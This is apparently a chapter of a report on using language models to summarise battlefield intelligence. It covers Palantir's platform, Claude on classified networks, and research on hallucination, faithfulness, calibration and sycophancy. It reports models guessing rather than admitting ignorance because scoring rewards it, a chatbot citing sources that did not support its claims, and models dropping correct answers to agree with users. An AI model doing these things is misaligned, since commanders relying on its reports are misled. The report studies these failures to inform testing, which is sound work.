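Here $r_i(d)$ is the document's position in list $i$, and $k$ is a constant, which Palantir's sample code sets to 60. A document at the top of one list and absent from the other scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A document in fiftieth place on both lists scores 2/110, or about 0.018, and ranks higher. The formula favours documents that both searches find, which is sensible for insurance policies. But the intercept about the bread might come first in a keyword search for the mill and not appear at all among reports whose meaning resembles "ammunition supply". Dozens of mediocre matches that appear on both lists could then push it out of the top five.

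Palantir acknowledges that when a tool fails to answer a question that the documents do answer, the fault often lies in retrieval. Customers can check which passages the model received, but an officer reading the answer may not think to do so. She can easily take "there are no reports of ammunition at the mill" to mean that no such reports exist, when the search failed to find them.

The model now writes its answer from the question and the passages. Palantir's *Retrieval context* explains that the people who configure a chatbot can also choose which properties of a record the model receives. By default, it receives every property that the software can print as text. If someone shortens the list to save space and leaves out the source's grade, the model cannot report that the prisoner was graded F6, however good it is at summarising.

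Source links let analysts open the original report and check an answer, but the model writes the links too. Palantir's chatbot displays a clickable reference if the model's answer includes one in the right format, and customers can add an instruction telling the model to do this. A link does not prove that the report supports the sentence, since a model can cite a real intercept for a claim that goes further than the intercept does. Testing is needed to find out how often this happens. The same model can also give different answers to the same question. Palantir's *AIP features* describes a tool that measures this variation and compares models on a customer's own test cases.

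The last step is drafting the report. NDTV also mentions a 2025 demonstration in which Claude wrote an intelligence report on Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases. Journalists had covered that attack widely, so a model had far more information to work with than five fragments about a mill.

An experiment described in Small Wars Journal shows a risk specific to drafting. Its designers used Palantir's Vantage software to set up several AI agents, which are language models with assigned tasks, for the early stages of planning an operation. A final agent compiled the briefing slides entirely from what the other agents had written, without access to the original scenarios. If another agent had dropped a caveat, the final agent could not have restored it.

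These losses add up along the chain. If each of the eight steps from ingestion to draft preserved the linguist's note 95 per cent of the time, and failures were independent, the note would reach the commander about two times in three. The 95 per cent figure is invented, and real failures are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows why testing only the model that writes the summary is not enough.

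### Claude on classified networks

On 7 November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside AIP, on servers from Amazon Web Services. The system was accredited for Impact Level 6, which covers material up to one level below top secret (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models*, 2024). The companies listed the intended uses as processing large amounts of complex data, finding patterns, reviewing and preparing documents, and helping officials make urgent decisions, with the officials keeping their authority to decide. Fortune reported that Claude was one of the few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks until a dispute with the department in 2026.

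The announcement included no test on intelligence reports. Its only figure came from an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents to cut part of its underwriting (deciding which risks to insure) from two weeks to three hours. This supports the claim that the software can process a lot of paperwork quickly. But intelligence analysts, unlike underwriters, often can't ask the people they are studying for missing information, and those people may speak in code.

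Palantir's November 2026 list of supported models includes Anthropic's Claude and models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Administrators can switch whole model families on or off for each organisation, according to Palantir's *Enable AIP features*. The list gives availability for lower government security levels but not for Impact Level 6, so it doesn't show which models a classified headquarters can choose.

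A choice of models protects a customer against depending on one supplier, but switching takes more work than picking another model from a menu. In March 2026, after President Trump had ordered the government to stop working with Anthropic, two people familiar with the Maven Smart System told Reuters that its developers had built many of its prompts and workflows with Claude. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software (Reuters, *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*).

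Seven months later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI and that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar's company had to carry out the replacement, so he had an incentive to describe it as smooth. Even if the change didn't interrupt any work, the new model may leave out different things from the old one, and staff would find out only by running both on the same reports.

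## What testing showed about summaries: invented, altered and missing facts

Researchers outside the armed forces regularly give several models the same documents or questions and count the mistakes. Most of these tests use news, science articles and trivia rather than intercepts and patrol reports, but they are the best public evidence on how machine-written summaries go wrong.

### Why a model fills a blank

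In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Researchers trace invented answers to both rounds of a model's training. In the first round, the model learns to predict text and becomes good at anything that follows a pattern, such as spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern. If the training text contains a person's birthday only once, such as in an obituary, or not at all, the model learns that a sentence about the birthday needs a date, but not which date.

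Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version for the journal *Nature*, put this mathematically. Suppose somebody mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones and uses the model to sort them, accepting every statement to which the model gives a high enough probability. Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

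Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of false statements in what the model writes, and $\mathrm{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the mixed statements that it sorts wrongly. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements it could write. The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. $\delta$ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and this round of training tends to make it small. When both terms are small, a model that sorts 10 per cent of the mixed statements wrongly will write falsehoods at least about 20 per cent of the time.

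The proof gives a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has been through only the first round of training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear repeatedly in training text. The rule does not explain every error, since models also invent references to books and articles that many web pages mention. Kalai and his co-authors suggest that neural networks are poorly suited to storing lists of titles.

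Most facts in an intelligence report are rarer in the training text than any birthday. Last night's intercept, for example, does not appear there at all. But a model summarising the intercept can copy from it instead of relying on memory, and the theorem does not cover how well it copies. The theorem matters more when information is missing. A spot report has a field for the enemy unit, and if the patrol did not identify the unit, the model can either leave the field blank or insert a plausible one.

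The second round of training should teach the model to leave a blank where it doesn't know a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right scores higher on average than a blank. Of the ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave a little. On SimpleQA, a set of trivia questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer mistakes because it often declined to answer.

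Their remedy is to print the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average, which is more than zero only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 9, the model should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. A headquarters might well set a penalty that large for wrong grid references.

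They also tested a simple check on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and withheld the answer if they did not. The published scores imply the following percentages before and after the check.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
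| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

Wrong answers fell by about two thirds in three of the models and by a third in Claude. Right answers fell too, so a developer who looks only at the share of right answers would reject the check. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the questions stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, which is worse than a program would have scored by answering "I don't know" every time.

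These are obscure questions (one asks for the years in which a Mexican general was vice-president), and the models had no documents to answer from, so the error rates of 28 and 47 per cent don't estimate how often summaries would contain errors. The experiment is better evidence that these models will usually guess at a missing fact when the question doesn't include an instruction not to.

### Whether better scoring would cure it

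Kalai works at OpenAI, which sells models and so has some reason to like an explanation that puts part of the blame on tests designed by others. The arithmetic of the scoring is still hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the problem it explains. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai's group names two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, without separating them by experiment.

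Some evidence suggests that the incentive matters. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), models that earned a moderate reward in training for "I don't know" gave significantly fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly the larger models. Human ranking of answers during training can add to the incentive created by the exams. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rank answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and a model trained on their rankings picks up the preference.

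Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They suspect that models cannot separate their errors from their knowledge well enough to withhold wrong answers without also withholding many right ones. In their simulation, a model that gets 25 per cent of questions wrong has to withhold 52 per cent of its right answers to reduce that error rate to 5 per cent. Even with the best separation of right from wrong that they found in published work on realistic questions, it would lose about 28 per cent of its right answers. The double-answer check in the table lost fewer, between 8 and 27 per cent, but it still left at least 9 per cent of the questions with a wrong answer.

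Puscas, writing for the UN's disarmament institute, regards hallucination as an intrinsic limitation of language models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that it is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Both are right, since a model that always declines never invents anything but is no use to a commander. She needs to know how many true facts she loses for each false one she avoids, and on Yona's figures she loses many. Yona and her co-authors would rather have the model give doubtful answers and mark them as doubtful. They want its wording to match its internal uncertainty, so that "I am confident" means it would probably give the same answer if asked again. They accept that a confident answer can still be wrong.

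### A faithful summary of a lie

Faithfulness is the degree to which a summary says only what its source documents say, whether or not those documents are true. The prisoner in the file on the mill told his interrogator that his battery had almost run out of shells. Even if he was lying, "A prisoner said two days ago that his battery was almost out of shells" is a faithful summary. "The enemy battery is almost out of shells" is unfaithful whether or not he was lying, because it states his claim as fact.

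The two faults need different fixes. Staff can catch an unfaithful summary by comparing it with the interrogation report, and a better model might not make the mistake. If the prisoner lied, they need another source, because comparing the two won't reveal the lie and a better model would repeat it just as accurately. News assistants, which are chatbots that answer questions about current events, have made mistakes like the one about the battery. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that some presented opinion or satire as fact.

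Some of the theory also ignores this distinction. *Innovation* (2026) observes that the framework from which Kalai's theorem developed defines a fact as any statement that can occur in the kind of documents used for training. By that definition, the prisoner's lie would be a fact if the documents contained it, and a correct report of something nobody had written down would be a hallucination. The simplification is reasonable in a proof, but relying on it in a headquarters would be dangerous.

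### What the mistakes look like

Unfaithful summaries often have a wrong or missing word or digit. Few contain an error as obvious as a battle that never took place. All the examples in this table are invented.

| In the reports | In the summary | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A rocket launcher is at grid 374 512 | A rocket launcher is at grid 347 512 | Shells land 2.7 km west of it |
| The 2nd Battalion left on 3 May | The 3rd Battalion left on 2 May | The staff looks for the wrong unit |
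| One Karim drives a lorry and another Karim commands mortars | Karim, a lorry driver, commands mortars | The driver becomes a target |
| The bridge will not carry tanks | The bridge will carry tanks | The bridge collapses under the first one |
| The house is possibly a command post | The house is a command post | The house goes on the target list |
| One patrol heard shelling on Tuesday night | The enemy shells the road at night | Convoys switch to daylight, when drones can see them |
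| Four reports describe a retreat, and one describes new fuel dumps near the river | The enemy is retreating | The attack comes as a surprise |
| The road was clear in January, and the enemy mined it in March | The road is clear | A convoy drives into the mines |
| A soldier on the radio says "We have two three-hundreds" | The enemy has two S-300 missile launchers | Aircraft avoid a valley with two wounded men in it |

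The last row depends on Russian military slang, in which a "three-hundredth" is a wounded man. A literal translation loses that meaning, and dialect words cause the same problem. If one program translates the call and another accurately summarises the translation, the summary can still be wrong. Comparing the summary with the translation would not reveal the error, so somebody has to go back to the recording.

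Software can catch some of the other mistakes. A program can check whether each number and name in the summary appears in the reports, and it would flag 347 512 unless another report contained that grid reference. It would not flag the mistake about the driver, because "Karim", "lorry" and "mortars" are all in the source. It would also miss a dropped "not" or "possibly", because the omission adds no new word to the summary.

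Omissions are even harder to detect than invented or altered facts, because the summary contains no false sentence to find. If a summary describes a retreat accurately but leaves out fuel dumps, only a reader who already knew about the dumps would notice. Summaries are also meant to leave things out, so a tester first has to decide what the particular reader needed, and two experienced officers may disagree about that.

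### Summaries by people and by machines

The best recent comparison, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, June 2026), tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on five collections of texts, including very long documents, sets of documents on one subject, and texts in 24 languages. Three crowd workers ranked each set of six summaries, one by a person and five by the models, without knowing which was which. They also scored each summary from 1 to 5 for information, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness.

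The workers ranked the human summary above any given model's in 66 to 90 per cent of comparisons. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on information and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. Machine text that is slightly easier to read but slightly less faithful is awkward for an intelligence staff. Liu's group suspects that earlier studies often found machine summaries as good as human ones or better because raters only had to say which summary they preferred overall, which rewarded smooth writing.

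A gap of half a point out of five is not large, and it can't be converted into mistakes per page. The group also used four automatic methods that split each summary into single claims and checked them against outside sources. Human summaries scored higher on all four, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. The models made mistakes more often in claims that needed reasoning or combined several pieces of information. The human lead on information and faithfulness grew when the group replaced the existing human summaries with newly written ones, which the models could not have been trained on.

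The models followed the order of the source more closely than people did and shortened it less, and both differences matter for military use. A staff officer puts the most important item first, but a summary that keeps the order of the file may leave the intercept about the mill in the last paragraph.

On the science articles, human summaries scored below the models' average when testers checked them only against the source, but their scores recovered when testers allowed outside knowledge. People had added correct background, which counts as invention in a source-only check. The linguist's note that "bread" means shells is this kind of background. Testers checking only against the intercept would mark it as an error, so whoever tests a military system has to include such notes among the sources.

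Older results look much worse. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, had five models summarise what a set of documents said about a particular topic, and found that on average up to 75 per cent of a summary's content was hallucinated. Errors were more likely towards the end of a summary. The researchers also asked for summaries on topics that the documents did not mention. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote one anyway about 79 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o did so 44 per cent of the time.

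Developers have replaced both models, and Liu's study measured different things, so comparing the two sets of numbers would not reveal how much models have improved. The trick question is still worth using, because an officer who asks what today's reports say about mines needs to be told if the reports don't mention them. Any headquarters could put a hundred such questions to its own system in an afternoon and count the invented answers.

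### Journalists check the answers

In a 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, professional journalists judged how chatbots handled the news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 22 organisations in 18 countries examined more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They did this in June and July 2025, according to the BBC/EBU toolkit.

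Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the AI assistants' answers, serious problems with sources in 31 per cent, and major factual errors in 20 per cent, according to DW, the German international broadcaster, which took part in the study. Counting smaller faults, 81 per cent of answers had a problem, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. The AI Track's *AI Assistants Misrepresent News in Nearly Half of Responses, Study Finds* cites an answer that named Francis as the current Pope months after his death, which, as with the mired road, presented old information as current.

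The broadcasters are not neutral, because chatbots compete with them for readers. The EBU also used the announcement of the results to press regulators to enforce existing laws (EBU, 2025). The broadcasters chose the standard for a "significant" problem, which included missing context as well as false statements, so the 20 per cent figure for factual errors is more useful than the 45 per cent. One wrong answer in five is still far too many for a duty officer, and bias is unlikely to explain errors such as naming a dead Pope as the current one.

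The assistants also had to answer questions about events rather than summarise a file. They could fail by finding the wrong article, relying on old training text or misreading the right article, and the headline figures combine all these failures. A military system that searches only its own reports will not retrieve satire websites, but it will still contain old reports, such as the January one about the road. The models tested are now more than a year old, and the BBC had already seen some improvement since a smaller study in February 2025.

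### From news stories to scraps of radio

Little of this evidence comes from military text. Johansson and Riihonen (2025) wrote in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, a paper for a NATO symposium in May 2025, that there was not yet much scientific literature on military uses of these models. The two researchers, from Tampere University in Finland, asked Microsoft Copilot (then based on GPT-4 Turbo) to summarise a mission report and parts of a handbook. They thought it performed well, and it kept the essential points when they asked for other lengths and formats.

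This trial was informal and unscored, so it shows that a model can produce a decent summary of a mission report, but not how often it fails to. The testers also asked Copilot which military documents were worth summarising. When they repeated that conversation on a different day, its suggestions changed for no apparent reason. They considered this inconsistency a major concern for any military use.

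The percentages from news and science therefore do not apply to a file like the one on the mill, but the same kinds of mistake will probably appear, because they arise from how models produce text. The military task may be easier in one respect, since patrol reports are short and a model is less likely to lose track of details in half a page than in a whole book.

In most other respects, summarising battlefield reports looks harder than summarising news, because the reports are fragments that nobody has yet reconciled. News stories also repeat important facts, so a model that skips one mention can pick up another, but the linguist's note appears only once. The 2026 models had the most trouble with claims that combine several pieces of information, and commanders have intelligence staffs to produce such claims. Summaries of battlefield reports would probably omit more facts and leave out more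 of the sources' doubts than summaries in a test on news, but only a scored test on realistic reports can establish how many more.

### One per cent, fifty times

Suppose that such a test gave an excellent result, with only 1 claim in 100 wrong. A two-page intelligence summary can easily contain 50 claims, if every time, place, number and name counts as one. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 claims are right is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61 per cent. The chance of at least one error is

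$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39.$$

A model that gets 99 per cent of its claims right will produce a summary containing at least one mistake about two times in five. If it gets 2 per cent of claims wrong, the chance rises to about 64 per cent. To bring that chance down to 5 per cent, the model would have to get only one claim in a thousand wrong.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the model places the mill in the wrong village, it may also get the road, the distance and the nearest unit wrong. The average is still half an error per summary, but the errors are concentrated in fewer summaries. If all 50 claims in a summary are always right or wrong together, only 1 summary in 100 contains mistakes, and every claim in it is wrong. If no summary ever has more than one error, 50 per cent of summaries contain a mistake. A customer therefore cannot work out how many summaries are safe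 to use from a supplier's error rate per claim alone.

A headquarters that reads 20 such summaries a day would receive about 10 wrong claims among 1,000. Many would be harmless, such as a misspelt village that everyone recognises. The calculation also doesn't count omissions. A summary with fifty correct claims about a retreat would get a perfect score even if it failed to mention the fuel dumps.

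### What retrieval improves and what it leaves

The usual remedy is retrieval. It addresses the cause that Kalai's theorem describes, because the model does not need to have learned a rare fact if a retrieved passage contains it. Vasankari and Koski cite the 2020 paper that introduced the method, which reported more specific and more factual answers than those of models relying on training alone. They consider this significant for armed forces, which need answers from their own documents with as few errors as possible. Kalai and colleagues agree that several studies have found fewer hallucinations with retrieval.

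Kalai's group adds that retrieval, where a model searches for information before answering, does not remove the reward for guessing. If the search finds nothing useful, a model trained on the usual tests still does better on average by answering than by admitting the failure. Retrieval also does not help with mistakes about text that is already in front of the model. When the group asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the right answer is 1. A newer kind of model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right, so some of these failures do disappear with better models. Working out how many lorries three patrols saw in total is also a counting task, so retrieval would not help an officer who asked a model to do it.

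*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), which is partly a reply to Kalai, argues that even with perfect retrieval a model may misread the passages, or fail to resolve a conflict between them or between a passage and what it learned in training. If thousands of old web pages place an enemy brigade at its peacetime barracks, but one patrol report from last night places it at the river, the model has to follow the patrol report. Yona and colleagues argue that a system that decides for itself when to search needs to estimate its own uncertainty, both to decide when to look something up and to judge how far to trust what it finds.

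Citations make a summary easier to check. If each of the 50 claims has a link and each link takes a minute to follow, an officer can check the summary in 50 minutes, whereas reading the 219 flagged reports in the earlier example took over seven hours. But she has to follow the links. In the EBU study, 31 per cent of answers had serious problems with sources and 20 per cent had major factual errors, so an answer can be right and still cite the wrong source. That matters more in intelligence than in most other work, because the grade depends on the source. If a summary cites the intercept for a true statement about the mill that came from the prisoner, the statement seems much better founded than it is.

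Links also lead only to the reports the model used, so the officer still has to read the others to find out what the summary left out.

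## What testing showed about inference and confidence

A commander can ask a language model to summarise the reports about the mill or to infer what the enemy is doing there. Her staff can check the summary against the file, but they cannot check an inference that the enemy is stocking shells in the same way, because no report states it. The inference assumes that "bread" means shells, that the men on the radio meant this mill and not another in the district, and that the lorries came after the satellite had passed.

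An analyst usually notices when she goes beyond the reports and starts to infer, if only because she will have to defend her conclusion. A language model generates reported facts and inferences in the same way, by computing a probable next token. Written reports also tend to move from facts to a conclusion, so a model that has just listed the facts is likely to add one. A summary can therefore include "The enemy is stocking shells at the mill" without marking it as a guess, and the commander won't know that it is one, though it may be right.

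*LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) reports that, in exercises modelled on intelligence analysis, the models summarised well but struggled to work out how information from several documents fitted together. In one case a model connected two people because their names were similar. Developers have since replaced those models with ones that reason much better on many tests, so the example is better evidence of the kind of mistake models make than of how often they make it.

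For a 2025 thesis, Andrew Keith, a student at the US Air Force's graduate school for strategists, had ChatGPT and DeepSeek classify the political aims of states in past wars. According to Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*, ChatGPT agreed with a human research team in 60 per cent of cases and DeepSeek in 53 per cent. Keith concluded that decision-makers cannot blindly trust such models for high-level strategic analysis.

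Those percentages are hard to interpret without two other numbers. One is the number of categories, since random guessing would score about 50 per cent with two categories and about 10 per cent with ten. The other is how often a second human team would have agreed with the first, because historians disagree about war aims. The thesis was also mainly about a computerised war game that the research organisation RAND built in the 1980s. Air University's *Modernizing Nuclear Wargaming, Simulation Realism, and the Lessons Learned Pipeline* recounts that the game's automated American and Soviet leaders, "Sam" and "Ivan", followed rules so complex that military staff could no longer interpret them, and that users gave up on the game as a practical tool.

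### What an analyst has to put on the page

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets rules for inference by American intelligence analysts. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Analysts who express a probability in words must use terms from one of two fixed sets.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
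|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The British scale differs slightly, with "likely" stopping at about 75 per cent. A model's training text contains both scales, along with far more ordinary English in which "likely" has no number attached.

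Directive 203 separates likelihood, which concerns the event, from confidence, which concerns the basis for the judgement. If you have tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads, you can say with high confidence that the next toss has an even chance of heads. If you know nothing about a football match, you might also call it even, but with low confidence. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. Our analyst would therefore have to call the delivery of shells likely in one sentence and say in another that her confidence is low.

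She also has to distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, and to consider other explanations, such as the possibility that the mill really is receiving bread. A companion rule, ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, calls for a numbered reference whenever a judgement or confidence level depends on a particular source.

NATO's letters and numbers grade only one source and one item, whereas under Directive 203 analysts are asked to describe in words whatever affects a source's quality, including its age, access, motives and possible deception. Neither system lets an analyst add grades together, so two F6 reports, whose sources and contents nobody can yet judge, do not make one B2. A model could also easily misread the grade and describe an F6 report as worthless, because F and 6 come last on their scales and F means fail in American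 schools.

Air University's list of questions for Air Force researchers includes how to verify that a model complies with Directive 203. A program can easily confirm that a draft uses only approved terms, that every judgement has a reference, and that no sentence mixes likelihood with confidence. But a model can pass all these checks even if the events it calls "likely" happen only one time in five.

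### Whether 80 per cent means 80 per cent

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the claims to which it gives 80 per cent turn out to be true. No single claim can show this, so testers collect many and usually compute a Brier score,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability of claim $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Zero is perfect. Anyone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

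Suppose a model makes five claims about the river crossing, gives each 90 per cent confidence, and three are true. Each true claim adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and each false one adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so the total is 1.65 and the average is 0.33. An analyst who made the same five claims at 60 per cent confidence would score 0.24. Her score is lower, and therefore better, because she was wrong just as often but warned her commander that the claims were less certain.

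ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked how sure each was of its answer. Some questions needed arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day. A program that guessed and always stated 25 per cent would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing program. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of the newer models in the test.

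On the unknowable questions, models tended to output 25 per cent confidence, as a careful analyst would for a guess among four options. This is encouraging for intelligence work, but the test supplied the options and asked for a number, which a commander asking for a summary does not do.

Results were much worse on a harder test. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to pick 100 unsolved mathematical problems that it had at least an even chance of solving, and to estimate its chance of solving each one. The researchers excluded 13 problems that were already solved or badly stated. On the other 87, the model's estimates averaged 61.7 per cent, but it solved 10.3 per cent of the problems. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50 per cent every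 time.

The model's confidence scores were still useful for ranking. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75 per cent chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. A good ranking is enough for a headquarters that uses scores only to decide which reports to open first, but a commander who moves a reserve because of a score of 80 per cent is relying on the number itself. The experiment tested one model forecasting its own success in one branch of mathematics, on problems it chose because it was optimistic about them, so the same sixfold exaggeration should not be expected in intelligence reports.

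Language models compute probabilities but are bad at stating them, because the probabilities they compute are for the next token, and a stated confidence is just more tokens. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. If an intelligence staff finds that claims the model states with 80 per cent confidence come true 60 per cent of the time, it can read 80 as 60. But it has to learn the outcomes first, and intelligence staffs often never do. The correction may also stop working when the material changes, for instance because the enemy has adopted new codes.

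### What a model means by "possible"

Most summaries express doubt in words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, had 19 models rate 11 expressions of likelihood from 0 to 100, and compared the ratings with a synthesis of 20 studies of people. The models' ratings put the expressions in the same order as people's ratings did, and matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models rated most of the other expressions somewhat higher than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

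"Possible" is not one of Directive 203's terms, but patrols and linguists use it constantly. If a patrol reports a possible command post and means roughly one chance in three, a model could treat the word as an even chance and report it as "roughly even chance". That phrase is on the directive's approved list, so it looks more rigorous than the patrol's wording.

Petridis and colleagues tested the words on their own, but the rest of a sentence can change how they are understood. They describe an earlier experiment in which models gave the same expression a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they had learned to treat as true. People showed the same bias, but much less of it. So a model trained on thousands of pages that place the brigade at its barracks might assign a higher probability to "probably at its barracks" than to "probably at the river".

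A model can understand a word for doubt correctly and still use it at the wrong times. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to express their doubts in words, converted the words into numbers using a table of human ratings, and checked whether the doubtful answers were more often wrong. The words predicted mistakes better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but worse than chance in GPT-4o's answers to a set of school mathematics problems. Both models are now old. They also found that adjusting the numbers to fit each model's record made its words more informative, which suggests that a headquarters might need a separate table for every model it installs.

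### The same question, asked again

If a model changes its answer when the file hasn't changed, at least some of its confidence was misplaced. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth tested for such changes in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024). They gave five models a fictional confrontation between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and asked what the president should do. Each model answered 20 times per simulation. Software then compared the answers in pairs, on a scale where 0 means identical texts and 1 usually means unrelated ones. In trials on other text, swapping in synonyms gave a score of about 0.08, and changing the meaning gave about 0.37. The researchers treated 0.25 and above as a real difference in content.

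All five models scored above that level, and some pairs of answers recommended actions with little or nothing in common. The team then turned off the randomness in how the models pick words and asked the same question in different words. For most of the models, rewording could change the advice more than the randomness had. So even if an officer gets consistent answers by repeating a question word for word, a colleague who phrases it differently may get different advice.

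The models date from 2023 and 2024, and what to advise a president is an unusually open question, on which two competent officers would also differ. A factual question such as "Are there shells at the mill?" leaves less room for variation. Consistency is only a partial check, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Still, asking twice in different words takes seconds, and if the answers conflict, the staff knows it has to read the reports.

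When Johansson and Riihonen questioned Microsoft Copilot about military uses of language models, it recommended itself for wargames and later, in the same conversation, denied being suitable for them. It refused to process PDF files on one occasion and handled them without difficulty on another. When they pressed it about surveillance, it cited sources that did not contain what it claimed, and its corrections were worse than the original answers. In another conversation, when they complained about its sources, it suggested that they do their own research. But it also condensed thousands of lines of dialogue from a drone operation into a coherent incident report. They found that it gave brilliant answers and nonsense in the same confident tone, which made the nonsense hard to spot. They did not score these conversations or their trial of its summaries, and the chatbot they used is now outdated.

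### Questions that contain their answer

Language models tend to agree with the user, often at the expense of the truth, which researchers call sycophancy. "The shells are at the mill, aren't they?" is therefore a worse question than "What do we know about the mill?" Johansson and Riihonen called Copilot a "yes man" because it described almost any military use they raised as realistic until they had objected several times.

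*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measures sycophancy on exam questions that a model knows, meaning that it answers them correctly and still does so when the options are reordered. The tester then states a wrong opinion. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, switched away from the right answer in response to at least one such opinion on 32.8 per cent of the questions. Objecting without giving a reason or an alternative overturned 38.6 per cent of Llama's answers but only 0.8 per cent of those from Google's Gemma-2-9B. These are small, older models, and their rates are a poor guide to those of the large models in a headquarters. But the difference between them suggests that a buyer can test for this fault and choose a model that has less of it.

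The wording of a prompt also affects how readily a model agrees. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models agreed considerably more with assertions than with questions, and more again when the user wrote in the first person. A colonel would naturally phrase a judgement this way, as in "I believe they are stocking shells at the mill." *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work showing that models move further towards a user's belief than the evidence in that belief would justify.

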